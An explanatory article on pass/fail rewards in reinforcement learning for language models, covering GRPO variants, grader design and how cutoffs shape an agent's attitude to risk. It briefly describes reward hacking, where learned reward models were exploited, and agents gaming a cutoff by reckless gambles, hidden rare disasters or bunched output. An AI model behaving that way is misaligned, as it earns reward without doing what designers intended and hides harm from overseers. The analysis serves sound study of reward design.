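# Threshold and binary rewards: what agents learn from pass/fail training signals

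## What a threshold reward is and how training uses it

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number that rates the result, and learns to favour actions that lead to higher numbers. A threshold reward is 1 when the outcome reaches a set level and 0 when it falls short. Developers use such rewards to train language models in mathematics and programming, where a short script can check an answer. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company trained it using only rule-based checks on its answers and their format, without any worked solutions to imitate. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

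### From a reward to a change in the model

Training changes the policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each action an agent could take in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, and the simplest approach is to treat the whole answer as one action, so the policy is the model's probability distribution over answers. The reward is the number a grader gives an answer. Because the model samples its answers at random, it can earn 1 on one try and 0 on the next for the same prompt. The goal of training is therefore to increase the expected reward, which is the average reward over all possible answers, weighted by their probabilities.

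OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to the company's service for customers who want to train a model on their own tasks, describes the procedure as a loop. The system samples several answers to each prompt, grades them, and adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The adjustment is a policy-gradient update. Writing π(o) for the probability of answer o and R(o) for its reward, the update moves the weights in the direction

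∇J = E[ R(o) · ∇ log π(o) ],

where J is the expected reward and ∇ means "the direction in the weights that raises this fastest". For each sampled answer, the algorithm finds the weight change that would make that answer more probable, multiplies it by the reward, and averages the results.

The formula does not use the slope of the reward, so it works even when the reward jumps from 0 to 1. Such a reward has no useful slope because it is flat on both sides of the jump. The update gets its direction from the policy's random sampling instead. Some sampled answers pass and others fail, and the update changes the weights to make the passing answers more likely.

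In practice, trainers subtract a baseline from each reward to measure how far an answer is above or below the average. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes the baseline from other answers to the same question. Proximal policy optimisation, the older method that GRPO simplifies, needs an additional value model to supply the baseline. GRPO samples a group of answers with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, and gives answer i the "advantage"

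Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

*DeepSeek-R1* sampled 16 answers per question. Suppose 4 of the 16 pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing answer gets −0.58. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the question provides no learning signal in that round. Otherwise, the strength of the signal depends on the pass rate. GRPO also clips each update to keep the new policy near the one that produced the samples.

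Many trainers add a KL penalty, which discourages the model's output distribution from moving away from its starting distribution. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the model's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is now than it was under the starting model. It is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the model favours answers that were rare at the start. DeepSeek's researchers set β to just 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty limited change from a recent version more than from the original model. Other trainers omit the penalty, so their objective contains only the grader's verdicts. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to do mathematics with software tools, drops it to help exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also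 omits it.

### The cutoff and the pass rate

Let y be the score of an outcome and c the cutoff. The threshold reward is

R = 1 if y ≥ c, and R = 0 if y < c.

Its expected value takes one line to work out:

E[R] = 1 · P(y ≥ c) + 0 · P(y < c) = P(y ≥ c) = p.

So the expected reward is the pass rate p, the probability that the current policy's output passes on the task. An agent that maximises a threshold reward maximises its chance of passing, and the score affects training only by determining whether an output passes. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bases his analysis of GRPO on this identity and the matching variance, p(1 − p). *Goldilocks RL* (2026) likewise models each verdict as a biased coin toss that gives 1 with probability p. When a training run uses a pass/fail grader, its "mean reward" curve therefore plots the pass rate.

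Take, as a standing example, a task with scores from 0 to 100. An agent's score varies from attempt to attempt, following a normal distribution around its expected score with a spread (standard deviation) of σ = 10, so about two attempts in three land within 10 points of the expected score. The agent's capability μ is the highest expected score it can reach. When the agent works at its capability, its pass rate is

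p = Φ((μ − c)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With the cutoff at 70, an agent of capability 60 passes 16% of the time, one of capability 70 half the time, and one of capability 80 about 84% of the time. A normal curve has tails that run past 0 and 100, which no real score could do. For a cutoff well inside the scale this hardly matters, since an impossible 104 and a perfect 100 both pass.

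### Four rewards that look alike

The formula for R applies to cases where designers wanted different things, and people also confuse threshold rewards with rewards that have a different formula.

Some goals are yes-or-no by nature, such as producing a valid proof or the right final answer to an arithmetic problem. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a training reward of this kind, which is 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. This can be made to fit the notation above by letting y take only the values 0 and 1, but the reward discards no information because there was no finer score to threshold.

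Some pass/fail rewards put a cutoff on a quality that varies by degree. For example, an object detector draws boxes around things in photographs, and a standard measure of its quality is overlap: the area the drawn box shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover. Overlap ranges continuously from 0 to 1. If the designer gives a reward of 1 for any overlap above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, a box with overlap 0.51 gets the same reward as one with 0.95, and a box with 0.49 gets the same reward as a complete miss. The designer could have chosen a different cutoff or none. Requiring a program to pass all its tests is also a cutoff on a graded quality, set at 100%, if a program that passes 9 tests of 10 achieves most of the goal. If the program is worthless unless every test passes, the goal itself is yes-or-no.

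A capped reward, such as min(y, 70)/70, rises with the score up to a cap. Like the threshold reward, it doesn't increase above 70, but it does increase with every point gained below 70. The expected rewards for the standing example are as follows, with scores centred on the value in the left-hand column.

| Expected score | Threshold reward, cutoff 70 | Graded reward, y/100 | Capped reward, min(y, 70)/70 |
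|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 60 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 80 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Raising the expected score from 60 to 80 adds 0.68 to the expected threshold reward but only 0.14 to the expected capped reward. Any single outcome earns a threshold reward of 0 or 1, but the expected rewards in the threshold column rise smoothly because the score varies randomly around its expected value.

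A reward that arrives only at the end of a task may or may not be pass/fail. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy reward was pass/fail and came at the end, since the grader checked only the final answer. But *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that work, describes an end-of-task puzzle reward that gives partial credit for the share of empty cells the model fills correctly, plus a large bonus for a complete solution. Binary rewards can also arrive throughout a task. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) uses a small grid world in which the agent earns 1 or 0 at each of 200 time steps, depending on whether it has sated its hunger. Each reward is binary, but the total can range from 0 to 200, so the agent can raise it by doing slightly better.

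### The two jobs of a reward

A reward defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected reward. It also has to guide learning towards that policy from a starting point that may be nowhere near it. Booth and colleagues examined what happens when designers try to do both with one function. They note that a reward matching the true aim of a task is often success-or-nothing and hard to learn from, so practitioners replace it with a denser one and tune that by trial and error. Of the 24 experts they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

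Their grid world shows how the replacement can go wrong. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Rewarding the agent only when its hunger is sated matches the aim exactly. Adding a reward for sated thirst helps many algorithms learn the task faster and more easily, because the agent learns that water is useful before it has eaten. But if that reward is too high, the best policy is to go to the water and keep drinking. When Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to design a reward for this world, 53% wrote one whose best policy was not the one they intended. The task was a toy problem on a 4-by-4 grid, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the mistake occurs elsewhere, but it shows that specialists make it even when they can see the whole task.

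A cutoff can define the goal well but give a model little to learn from, or the reverse. "The proof is valid" defines the goal perfectly but gives no guidance to a model that has never produced a valid proof. OpenAI tells its customers that a model with a 0% success rate on a task cannot improve through reinforcement fine-tuning. The detector's cutoff at 0.5 may have the opposite fault. An average detector clears it often enough to learn from, but sloppy boxes that nobody wanted also earn full reward. Partial credit can help a model that never succeeds, but it can also cause problems of its own, as it did in the water example.

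### Graders in use

A pass/fail grader is the program, test suite or model that marks an output 1 or 0 during training. Mroueh groups automatic checks into three types. Correctness checks compare the answer with a reference by matching strings or, where no reference exists, use another language model to judge the answer. Execution checks run the generated code, often against unit tests (small programs that each test one required behaviour). Constraint checks cover the form of the output, such as whether the model put its reasoning between the required markers.

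OpenAI's *Graders* documents a wider range of rewards, since a grader can return any number from 0 to 1. A string-check grader returns 1 if the output equals or contains the reference text and 0 otherwise. A text-similarity grader scores how closely the output resembles the reference text, a model grader returns a score that a second language model assigns within a fixed range, and a Python grader runs the customer's own scoring code. A combined grader does arithmetic on the other graders' scores. Its formula can include a minimum function, which is enough to build a capped reward.

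Similarity graders also take a pass threshold, and a score at or above it counts as a pass, according to LangChain's *EvalTextSimilarityGrader*, a reference page for OpenAI's software. Setting a pass threshold does not by itself create a threshold reward. In OpenAI's example, a grader checks a name by similarity, with a pass threshold of 0.9, and an email address by exact match, then averages the two scores. OpenAI says an output with the wrong email can score anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so the raw similarity enters the average and the threshold only labels it as a pass or fail. A customer who wants a score of 1 above the cutoff and 0 below it can write that comparison in a Python grader.

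OpenAI is withdrawing the product. It closed fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Models already trained will run until OpenAI retires their base models. Graders in OpenAI's separate evaluation service will become read-only on 31 October 2026 and shut down on 30 November, according to its *Deprecations* page. The documentation is still a useful catalogue of grader designs, and Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes largely the same set on its own platform.

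The choice of grader can greatly change how difficult a task appears. In OpenAI's tutorial *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), o4-mini answers 100 medical questions with a short phrase each. The answers are scored 85% on text similarity and 15% on exact match, and the average in the first run is 0.57. Only 16 answers get a full score, which requires an exact match, so a pass/fail grader based on exact match would have given the same answers a pass rate of 16%. One answer, "gallstone ileus", gets a combined score of 0.82 but scores 0 on exact match because the reference has "gall stone ileus".

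The similarity score is also flawed, because it measures spelling. "Hypopituitarism" scores 0.48 against the reference "pituitary adenoma", although one is a hormone deficiency and the other a tumour. A cutoff can improve on both graders here. OpenAI classes mistakes that score 0.8 or more on the mixture as small differences and formatting issues, so a threshold reward with a cutoff of 0.8 would accept the gallstone answer and give "hypopituitarism" zero. It would still accept a wrong diagnosis if it were spelled enough like the right one.

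OpenAI generally advises using a smooth score instead of a pass/fail one, because gradual changes in the score help show the optimiser which changes matter. For its reasoning tasks, the *DeepSeek-R1* team used strict rules instead of learned reward models, which give graded scores, because it had seen these reward models exploited during large-scale training. This is called reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that does not achieve what the designer wanted. OpenAI's advice is meant to make the reward easier to learn from, while DeepSeek was concerned with which behaviour would earn the most reward. DeepSeek's base model already solved 15.6% of the competition problems, so it could learn without much guidance.

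## What a cutoff asks for: indifference and attitudes to risk

Suppose a fully trained agent always picks the strategy with the highest expected threshold reward. Its choices can look strange to anyone who expects it to pursue high scores.

### Indifference on each side

The reward is flat on both sides of the cutoff, so an agent gains nothing by improving work that is certain to pass and loses nothing by doing worse when it is certain to fail.

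Indifference to the size of a failure can lead an agent to choose a much worse strategy. With the cutoff at 60, a careful strategy might score 60 on 80% of attempts and 59 on the rest, while a reckless one scores 60 on 81% and 0 on the rest. The careful strategy averages 59.8 and the reckless one 48.6, but the agent picks the reckless one because it passes one more time in a hundred. Likewise, a program that returns one wrong value and a program that wipes the user's files both earn 0 if they fail the test suite.

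An agent trained on a cutoff is indifferent to extra quality only in finished outcomes. While the score is still uncertain, aiming above the cutoff gives the agent a margin of safety. In the running example, with the cutoff at 70, raising the expected score from 70 to 80 lifted the pass rate from 50% to 84%, but going from 90 to 100 would add only about two percentage points. If extra quality takes effort or resources, the agent stops improving once the added safety is no longer worth them, and an agent with no uncertainty would stop exactly at the cutoff.

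### Why attitudes to risk reverse

Strategies often differ in spread as well as in expected score. A coding agent that has to speed up a slow program could tune the existing code, for a small but dependable gain, or rewrite it, which might make it far faster or break it. Write m for a strategy's expected score and s for its spread. If scores follow a normal distribution, each score is m + sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. The strategy passes when m + sZ ≥ c, which means Z ≥ (c − m)/s. The normal curve is symmetric, which gives the pass-rate formula from the previous section:

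p = P(Z ≥ (c − m)/s) = Φ((m − c)/s).

A higher mean always raises p, but the effect of spread depends on whether the mean is above or below the cutoff. If m is above c, a wider spread shrinks the ratio towards zero, and p falls towards one half. If m is below c, the ratio is negative, so a wider spread raises it towards zero and p towards one half. An agent that maximizes p therefore takes more risk when it expects to fall short and less when it expects to pass.

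The effect is strong enough to outweigh a better average. With the cutoff at 60:

| Expected score | Spread | (m − c)/s | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 5 | −1.00 | 16% |
| 50 | 15 | −0.67 | 25% |
| 65 | 5 | 1.00 | 84% |
| 70 | 15 | 0.67 | 75% |

Of the two strategies with means below 60, the agent chooses the one with a mean of 50 over the one with a mean of 55 because its scores are more spread out. Of the two with means above 60, it chooses 65 over 70 because the spread is narrower. With a graded reward such as y/100, it would choose the higher mean in both cases.

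The formula also shows how the agent trades mean against spread. The pass rate stays the same as long as (m − c)/s does, so an agent at mean 55 and spread 5 would accept a mean as low as 45 in exchange for a spread of 15. An agent at mean 65 and spread 5 would need a mean of at least 75 to accept that spread.

Biologists derived this reversal for small birds in winter, which die overnight if their energy reserves at dusk are too low. *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences* (Bateson, 2002) describes the clearest test. Experimenters offered yellow-eyed juncos, which are small North American songbirds, a choice between three seeds for certain and an even gamble between none and six. The birds preferred the gamble at 1°C, when three seeds per trial were too few to maintain their weight, and the certain option at 19°C, when three were enough. The wider evidence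 is patchy, and Bateson reports that two attempts to produce the effect by changing starlings' food intake failed.

Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, argue that such failures are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem, because the preference should be strong only near the threshold. They compare a gamble with a guaranteed outcome equal to its mean. With a cutoff of 60, a guaranteed 61 always passes, while a gamble with mean 61 and spread 15 passes 53% of the time. At a mean of 90, a gamble with the same spread passes 98% of the time, so the agent has little reason to avoid it. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since a weak preference can always be attributed to distance from the threshold unless the experimenter measures that distance separately.

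### Planners that switch between safe and risky play

In a task with many steps, an agent can change its attitude to risk as it learns whether it is ahead or behind. Kane and Simmons (2012), in *Risk-Variant Policy Switching to Exceed Reward Thresholds*, built a planner that does this. They start from a model of the environment that gives the probability and reward of each move. From it they compute one policy that maximises expected total reward and others that take more risks because they give extra weight to very high totals. They then simulate each policy many times from every state and record how much reward it collects.

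Before each action, the planner calculates how much more reward it needs to exceed the threshold. It then looks up which policy is most likely to earn that amount from the current state and follows that policy for one action.

Kane and Simmons compared switching with the risk-neutral policy in two settings. One was a version of Super Mario Bros, in which the risky policy more often tried to collect every coin or smash every monster, at a greater risk of dying. The other was a pizza delivery on a 10-by-10 grid. A loss means finishing without exceeding the threshold.

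| Setting | Threshold | Runs | Losses, risk-neutral | Losses, switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario, planner's own model | 30 | 1,000 | 228 | 187 |
| Mario, planner's own model | 100 | 1,000 | 919 | 738 |
| Mario, game simulator | 30 | 1,000 | 838 | 821 |
| Pizza delivery | −100 | 10,000 | 3,120 | 2,166 |
| Pizza delivery | −88.5 | 10,000 | 6,285 | 3,844 |

The gains are large where the planner's model is exactly right, because a planner needs accurate odds to choose its risks well, but they almost disappear in the game simulator. There, switching won 107 worlds that the risk-neutral policy lost, but lost 90 that the risk-neutral policy won, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At a threshold of 80 in the simulator, switching brought no improvement, which Kane and Simmons attribute to the threshold being close to the most the agent could achieve.

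The pizza task shows what the agent gives up. A safe move costs 6 and has an 80% chance of advancing one square. A risky move costs 2 and has a 9% chance of advancing one square, a 7% chance of advancing two, and otherwise goes nowhere. The average cost per square gained is 7.5 for safe moves and about 8.7 for risky ones, so the risk-neutral policy used only safe moves. But a lucky run of risky moves costs much less, and a driver who is running late needs such a run to arrive on time.

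Because this task is small, Kane and Simmons could also compute a policy that tracks its running total exactly. This policy performed about as well as switching, but it raised the number of states from 200 to 30,000 and took about 18 hours to compute instead of a few seconds. It took more risky moves as the total approached the threshold and returned to safe moves after passing it. This is probably because the total starts at zero and falls as costs accumulate, so a driver who passes the threshold has already missed the target. Only a small reward for delivering remains, and safe moves reach the customer at a lower average cost.

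### Agents that can design their own gambles

*Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2020) studies an agent with much more freedom than Kane and Simmons's planner, which had to choose from the moves available. In the paper's model, an employer offers a worker pay that depends on output. The worker chooses how hard to work, sees what output that work would produce, and can then add, at no cost, any random noise that leaves the average unchanged. The employer sees only the final output and cannot pay less than a fixed minimum.

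This applies to a threshold reward with, for example, a cutoff of 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. An agent whose work is worth 56 would fail if it submitted that work, but it can instead take a gamble that gives 70 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The average is still 56, but the agent now passes 80% of the time. In the same way, an agent whose work is worth x < 70 can pass with probability x/70, while an agent at 70 or above has no reason to gamble. The expected reward for work worth x is therefore min(x, 70)/70, the capped reward from the previous section.

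Barron and colleagues prove the general version. On a graph of payment against output, an agent that gambles freely can earn the height of the graph's concave closure, the lowest curve that lies on or above the graph and never bends upwards. For a single step, the closure is a straight ramp up to the cutoff followed by a flat line.

When the agent can gamble, each point of output below a cutoff of 70 adds the same 1/70 to its expected reward, so improving from 10 to 11 is worth as much as improving from 69 to 70. This defeats the purpose of a designer who chose the cutoff to make the last few points before it especially valuable. A capped reward would have given the agent the same incentive to work without the zeros from lost gambles. Gambling leaves average output unchanged, so it hurts only a designer who gives low outcomes more weight than the average does.

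The damage can be much worse when the scale has no natural lower limit. If the worst possible outcome is −1,000 instead of 0, the agent with work worth 56 can pass 98.7% of the time by accepting a 1.3% chance of −1,000. The agent has then replaced a modest shortfall with a rare disaster, and a designer who looks at a few dozen outcomes will probably see only passes. Barron and colleagues find that as the worst outcome becomes arbitrarily bad, motivating effort while deterring gambling becomes arbitrarily expensive.

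The pay schemes that leave the agent no reason to gamble are those that never bend upwards. Barron and colleagues show that, if the agent is neutral about risk in its pay, the best of these schemes for the employer is a straight line, a fixed amount plus a constant share of output. The employer would like to concentrate pay on the highest outputs, because they are the strongest evidence of effort, but that would lead the agent to gamble. A scheme that flattens out towards the top is also worse than a line. A line that pays the same for the worst output and gives the agent the same expected payoff pays less for other low outputs and more for high ones, so the agent works harder.

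If the employer is also neutral about risk, other schemes can tie with the straight-line scheme. One is a bonus paid only at the top of the scale, with the cutoff at 100. An agent that gambles freely and whose work is at level x passes with probability x/100, so its expected reward rises in a straight line with its work, although every outcome is either 0 or 100. If gambling carries a penalty for the agent that grows with the width of the gamble, the best scheme can bend upwards a little, but it still has no jump.

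The case against cutoffs depends on how freely the agent can gamble. The agent in Barron and colleagues' model can add risk without lowering the average return. In Palomino and Prat (2002), *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, a fund manager chooses a level of risk, and the expected return is highest at one level and falls on either side of it. Suppose returns are symmetric around their mean and the investor pays a bonus for reaching a cutoff set at the highest mean the manager can reach. At the level of risk with that mean, the manager earns the bonus half the time. At any other level the mean is below the cutoff and the manager earns the bonus less than half the time, so the manager chooses the level with the highest expected return. A higher cutoff leads the manager to take more risk. To put the cutoff in the right place, the investor has to know the highest reachable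 mean.

### Hard cases

Some tasks have no quality beyond passing, such as a proof that only has to be valid. The expected score is then the pass rate p, and the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), depends only on p, so the agent cannot trade a lower average for more risk. It should still take risks along the way if they raise its chance of passing. Kane and Simmons give the example of a losing hockey team that replaces its goalie with an extra attacker. This raises both the chance of a tying goal and the chance of losing by more, which makes sense if only the result counts. The program that wipes files is different because its designer cares how it fails but left that out of the score.

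Using several cutoffs reduces the problem. Suppose the reward rises by 0.2 at each of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. An agent whose work would score 56 no longer needs to risk a zero. It can take a gamble with an 80% chance of scoring 60 and a 20% chance of scoring 40, which gives an expected reward of 0.56, the same as a straight-line reward would give. A wider gamble between 0 and 100 with the same average score has the same expected reward, so the steps remove the need for large risks but don't discourage them.

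Two cutoffs can also favor the strategy with the highest average score when no single cutoff would. In an example from Palomino and Prat, scores run from 0 to 10. A safe strategy's scores are spread evenly between 4 and 6 and a wild one's evenly between 0 and 10, so both average 5. A third strategy averages 5.2, with 60% of its scores between 3 and 5 and the rest between 5 and 9. With any single cutoff, either the safe or the wild strategy passes at least as often as the third. But if a score of at least 3 earns a reward of 1, and a score of at least 6 earns 2 more, the expected reward is 1.6 for the third strategy, 1.5 for the wild one and 1 for the safe one.

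When the same cutoff applies in every period, an agent may be able to move output between periods, which Barron and colleagues show is mathematically equivalent to gambling. An agent that can produce 350 points over ten periods, with a cutoff of 70 in each, passes none of them if it produces 35 points per period, but passes five if it bunches its output, as salespeople with quotas do. If the agent cannot move work between periods or tasks, its expected total is the sum of the separate pass rates. The reversal then applies to each task separately, so the same agent can gamble on its hard tasks and play safe on its easy ones.

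Finally, some agents cannot change their spread. If every available strategy has the same s, the pass rate depends only on m, and the agent picks the highest mean, as it would under a graded reward. The reversal disappears, though the agent still gains little from improving when it is far from the cutoff. Palomino and Prat point out that the usual economic models of hidden effort assume that the agent cannot control risk. Simple bonuses can make sense for such an agent. Georgiadis and Szentes (2018) find in *Optimal Monitoring Design* that when an employer pays for each signal about a worker's hidden effort, the resulting contract has just two wages. But it is a strong assumption that every strategy has the same spread. When the coding agent chooses between tuning a program and rewriting it, it also chooses a spread, even though it cannot adjust risk separately.

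## How strongly a pass/fail grader teaches at different success rates

Under a pass/fail grader, training changes a policy fastest when it passes about half the time. The change slows towards zero as the pass rate approaches 0% or 100%.

### The signal from one prompt

A softmax policy is the simplest one that shows this. It holds an adjustable number z(o), the logit, for each possible answer o, and picks that answer with a probability π(o) proportional to e^z(o). Raising a single logit changes the pass rate p at the rate

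∂p/∂z(o) = π(o) · (R(o) − p).

Raising the logit of a passing answer o changes the pass rate p at the rate π(o)(1 − p), where π(o) is the probability that the policy gives that answer. For a failing answer, the rate is −π(o)p. The probabilities of the passing answers add up to p, so raising all their logits together increases the pass rate at the rate p(1 − p). The factor p appears because training can reinforce a passing answer only when the policy samples one, and 1 − p is the amount by which a pass exceeds the average reward.

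The training signal at pass rate p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 1%, or 25 times weaker. The pass rate itself climbs over 600 times more slowly at 1% than at 50%. To derive this, let θ be the logit of passing relative to failing, so that p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). A training step changes θ in proportion to p(1 − p), and a small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the step changes p in proportion to p²(1 − p)².

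All of a language model's answers depend on the same weights, so training on one prompt changes the answers to others, and a model can get better at a hard problem by training on easier ones. The formula treats each prompt's logits as separate, so it describes only what a prompt contributes to its own pass rate.

### What GRPO's division changes

For a prompt with pass rate p, the mean reward in a large group is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). GRPO divides by this standard deviation, which changes the strength of the training signal from p(1 − p) to √(p(1 − p)). The signal from a prompt with a 1% pass rate is then about 5 times weaker than from one with a 50% pass rate, compared with about 25 times weaker without the division.

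Mroueh calculates that, at success rate p, a pass gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a fail gets −√(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.1, a pass gets +3 and a fail gets −1/3, so one pass offsets nine fails and the totals balance. At p = 0.9, a pass gets +1/3 and a fail gets −3. Training therefore mostly reinforces the rare success on hard prompts and mostly penalises the rare mistake on easy ones.

Mroueh also proves that GRPO with a KL penalty raises the pass rate above its starting value. The result is easiest to read in odds, p/(1 − p). If each round of training finds the best policy for its objective, then

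new odds = starting odds × exp( 1 / (β√(p(1 − p))) ),

where p is the pass rate after the round before and β is the strength of the KL penalty. (A small constant that prevents division by zero is left out here.) The multiplier is always greater than 1, so the odds always end up above where they started. With a strong penalty of β = 1 and a starting pass rate of 0.1, the pass rate goes to 0.76, then 0.53, and settles at 0.45. A weaker penalty lets it settle higher.

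The proof requires a starting pass rate above zero, because the formula multiplies the odds of passing and zero odds would stay at zero. It also assumes that training does not clip its updates and that the policy can represent any distribution over answers. Mroueh shows that small errors in each round leave the pass rate close to the same limit. But no real run finds the best policy in every round, so the theorem is better evidence about the direction of training than about its speed.

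### Groups with nothing to compare

Those formulas treat the group as large. Real groups often have 8 or 16 answers, and Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact update for a group of any size. If k of G answers pass, the GRPO update is

(√(k(G − k))/G) × (average direction of the passing answers − average direction of the failing ones).

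An answer's direction here is the weight change that would make it more probable. With 8 answers, the multiplier is 0.5 for an even split and 0.33 for a single pass. It is zero when all pass or all fail, because the update needs both passes to move towards and failures to move away from. Scoring a failure as −1 instead of 0 doesn't help, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel any such shift or rescaling of the scores.

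All G answers pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a mixed group is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For a group of 8:

| Pass rate | p(1 − p) | √(p(1 − p)) | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 8% |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 57% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 99% |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 57% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 8% |

Bay and Yearick applied the same formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, and found that in 44% of groups of 8, all the answers would get the same grade. Small groups also weaken GRPO's boost to hard prompts. At a pass rate of 5%, the average update from a group of 8 is 54% of the large-group prediction. Reaching 95% of that prediction takes a group of 69 answers, compared with 11 at a pass rate of 50%.

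One remedy is to replace the uniform groups. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses "dynamic sampling", which discards groups that all pass or all fail and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed ones. Its developers introduced this because more prompts reach a 100% pass rate as training goes on, which leaves fewer useful groups in each batch and makes the updates noisier.

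The developers trained a 32-billion-parameter model, sampling 16 answers per prompt. With plain GRPO, the model scored 30 on the 2024 AIME. Four changes raised the score to 42, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50. Dynamic sampling gave the largest gain of the five changes, but the developers added them one after another, so the size of that gain may depend on the other four.

The extra sampling takes time. For a prompt with a 1% pass rate, a trainer samples about 13 groups of 8 on average to get one mixed group. *DAPO* argues that this need not slow training much, because a batch usually has to wait for its few longest answers anyway, and in its run dynamic sampling reached the same accuracy sooner. But *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that, with groups of 8, dynamic sampling used substantially more computation and didn't improve accuracy.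 It attributes this to the filter removing the correct answers to a prompt and leaving the wrong ones. DAPO's rule keeps or drops each group as a whole, so either that experiment used a different rule or the explanation is wrong, and I wouldn't put much weight on the paper's result.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises the better objection that DAPO, which uses the same group size for every prompt, discards most groups from hard prompts, so training concentrates on problems of middling difficulty. This would happen without the filter too, since the discarded groups would have contributed nothing. *Reinforce-Ada* varies the number of answers from prompt to prompt, but hard prompts can need many. At a pass rate of 1%, it takes about 230 answers to have a 90% chance of at least one pass.

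### Giving hard prompts more or less weight

A trainer can also change how much each mixed group counts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that a bias in GRPO's formula can make wrong answers grow longer and longer, and proposes a corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). One correction removes the division by the standard deviation, which returns the signal to p(1 − p), the true gradient of the average pass rate.

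Dr. GRPO omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so it gives less weight to the hardest and easiest prompts. On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises these prompts' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulation of 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled. Dr. GRPO follows the average pass rate more closely at each step, but its steps can be very small.

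*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) introduces MaxRL, which gives hard prompts even more weight than GRPO does by maximising the logarithm of the pass rate p. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so in the softmax example the signal becomes p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p. It is strongest on the hardest prompts and shrinks to zero as the pass rate approaches 1.

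The logarithm can be written as a series:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. Maximising log p means minimising a weighted sum of these chances over all k, with less weight on larger k. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, the chance that a single attempt fails. A group of N answers is enough to estimate the first N terms, and using them all multiplies the ordinary gradient by (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p. For a very hard prompt, this is close to N. With 16 answers and a pass rate of 0.1%, the multiplier is about 16, compared with 1,000 for the full logarithm.

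In code, the change is one line: divide by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. For a group of 10 answers, the three methods give these advantages:

| Passes out of 10 | Dr. GRPO: pass / fail | GRPO: pass / fail | MaxRL: pass / fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.9 / −0.1 | +3 / −0.33 | +9 / −1 |
| 5 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 |
| 9 | +0.1 / −0.9 | +0.33 / −3 | +0.11 / −1 |

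The choice matters most when the starting pass rate is low. In the softmax example, with exact gradients and a fixed step size, the time to raise the pass rate from a small p to one half is roughly 1/p under Dr. GRPO, 2/√p under GRPO and ln(1/p) under the full logarithm. Starting at 0.1% instead of 1% takes about nine times as long under Dr. GRPO, three times as long under GRPO and 1.4 times as long under the logarithm. MaxRL has a smaller advantage in practice because finite groups truncate the logarithm's series.

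Tajwar and colleagues trained a small model to solve mazes, comparing MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, a method that weights prompts the same way as Dr. GRPO. MaxRL did better with 4 attempts per maze than RLOO did with 128, and better with 16 than GRPO did with 128. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the older methods improved faster at first and peaked after about 10 passes through the data, but MaxRL overtook them after around 30. A team that can train only briefly might therefore still prefer GRPO.

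On language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks and preserved more variety in the answers. MaxRL's inventors ran these experiments themselves, so independent results would be valuable. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) has a similar aim, but it keeps DAPO's filter and amplifies the advantage of correct answers to hard prompts.

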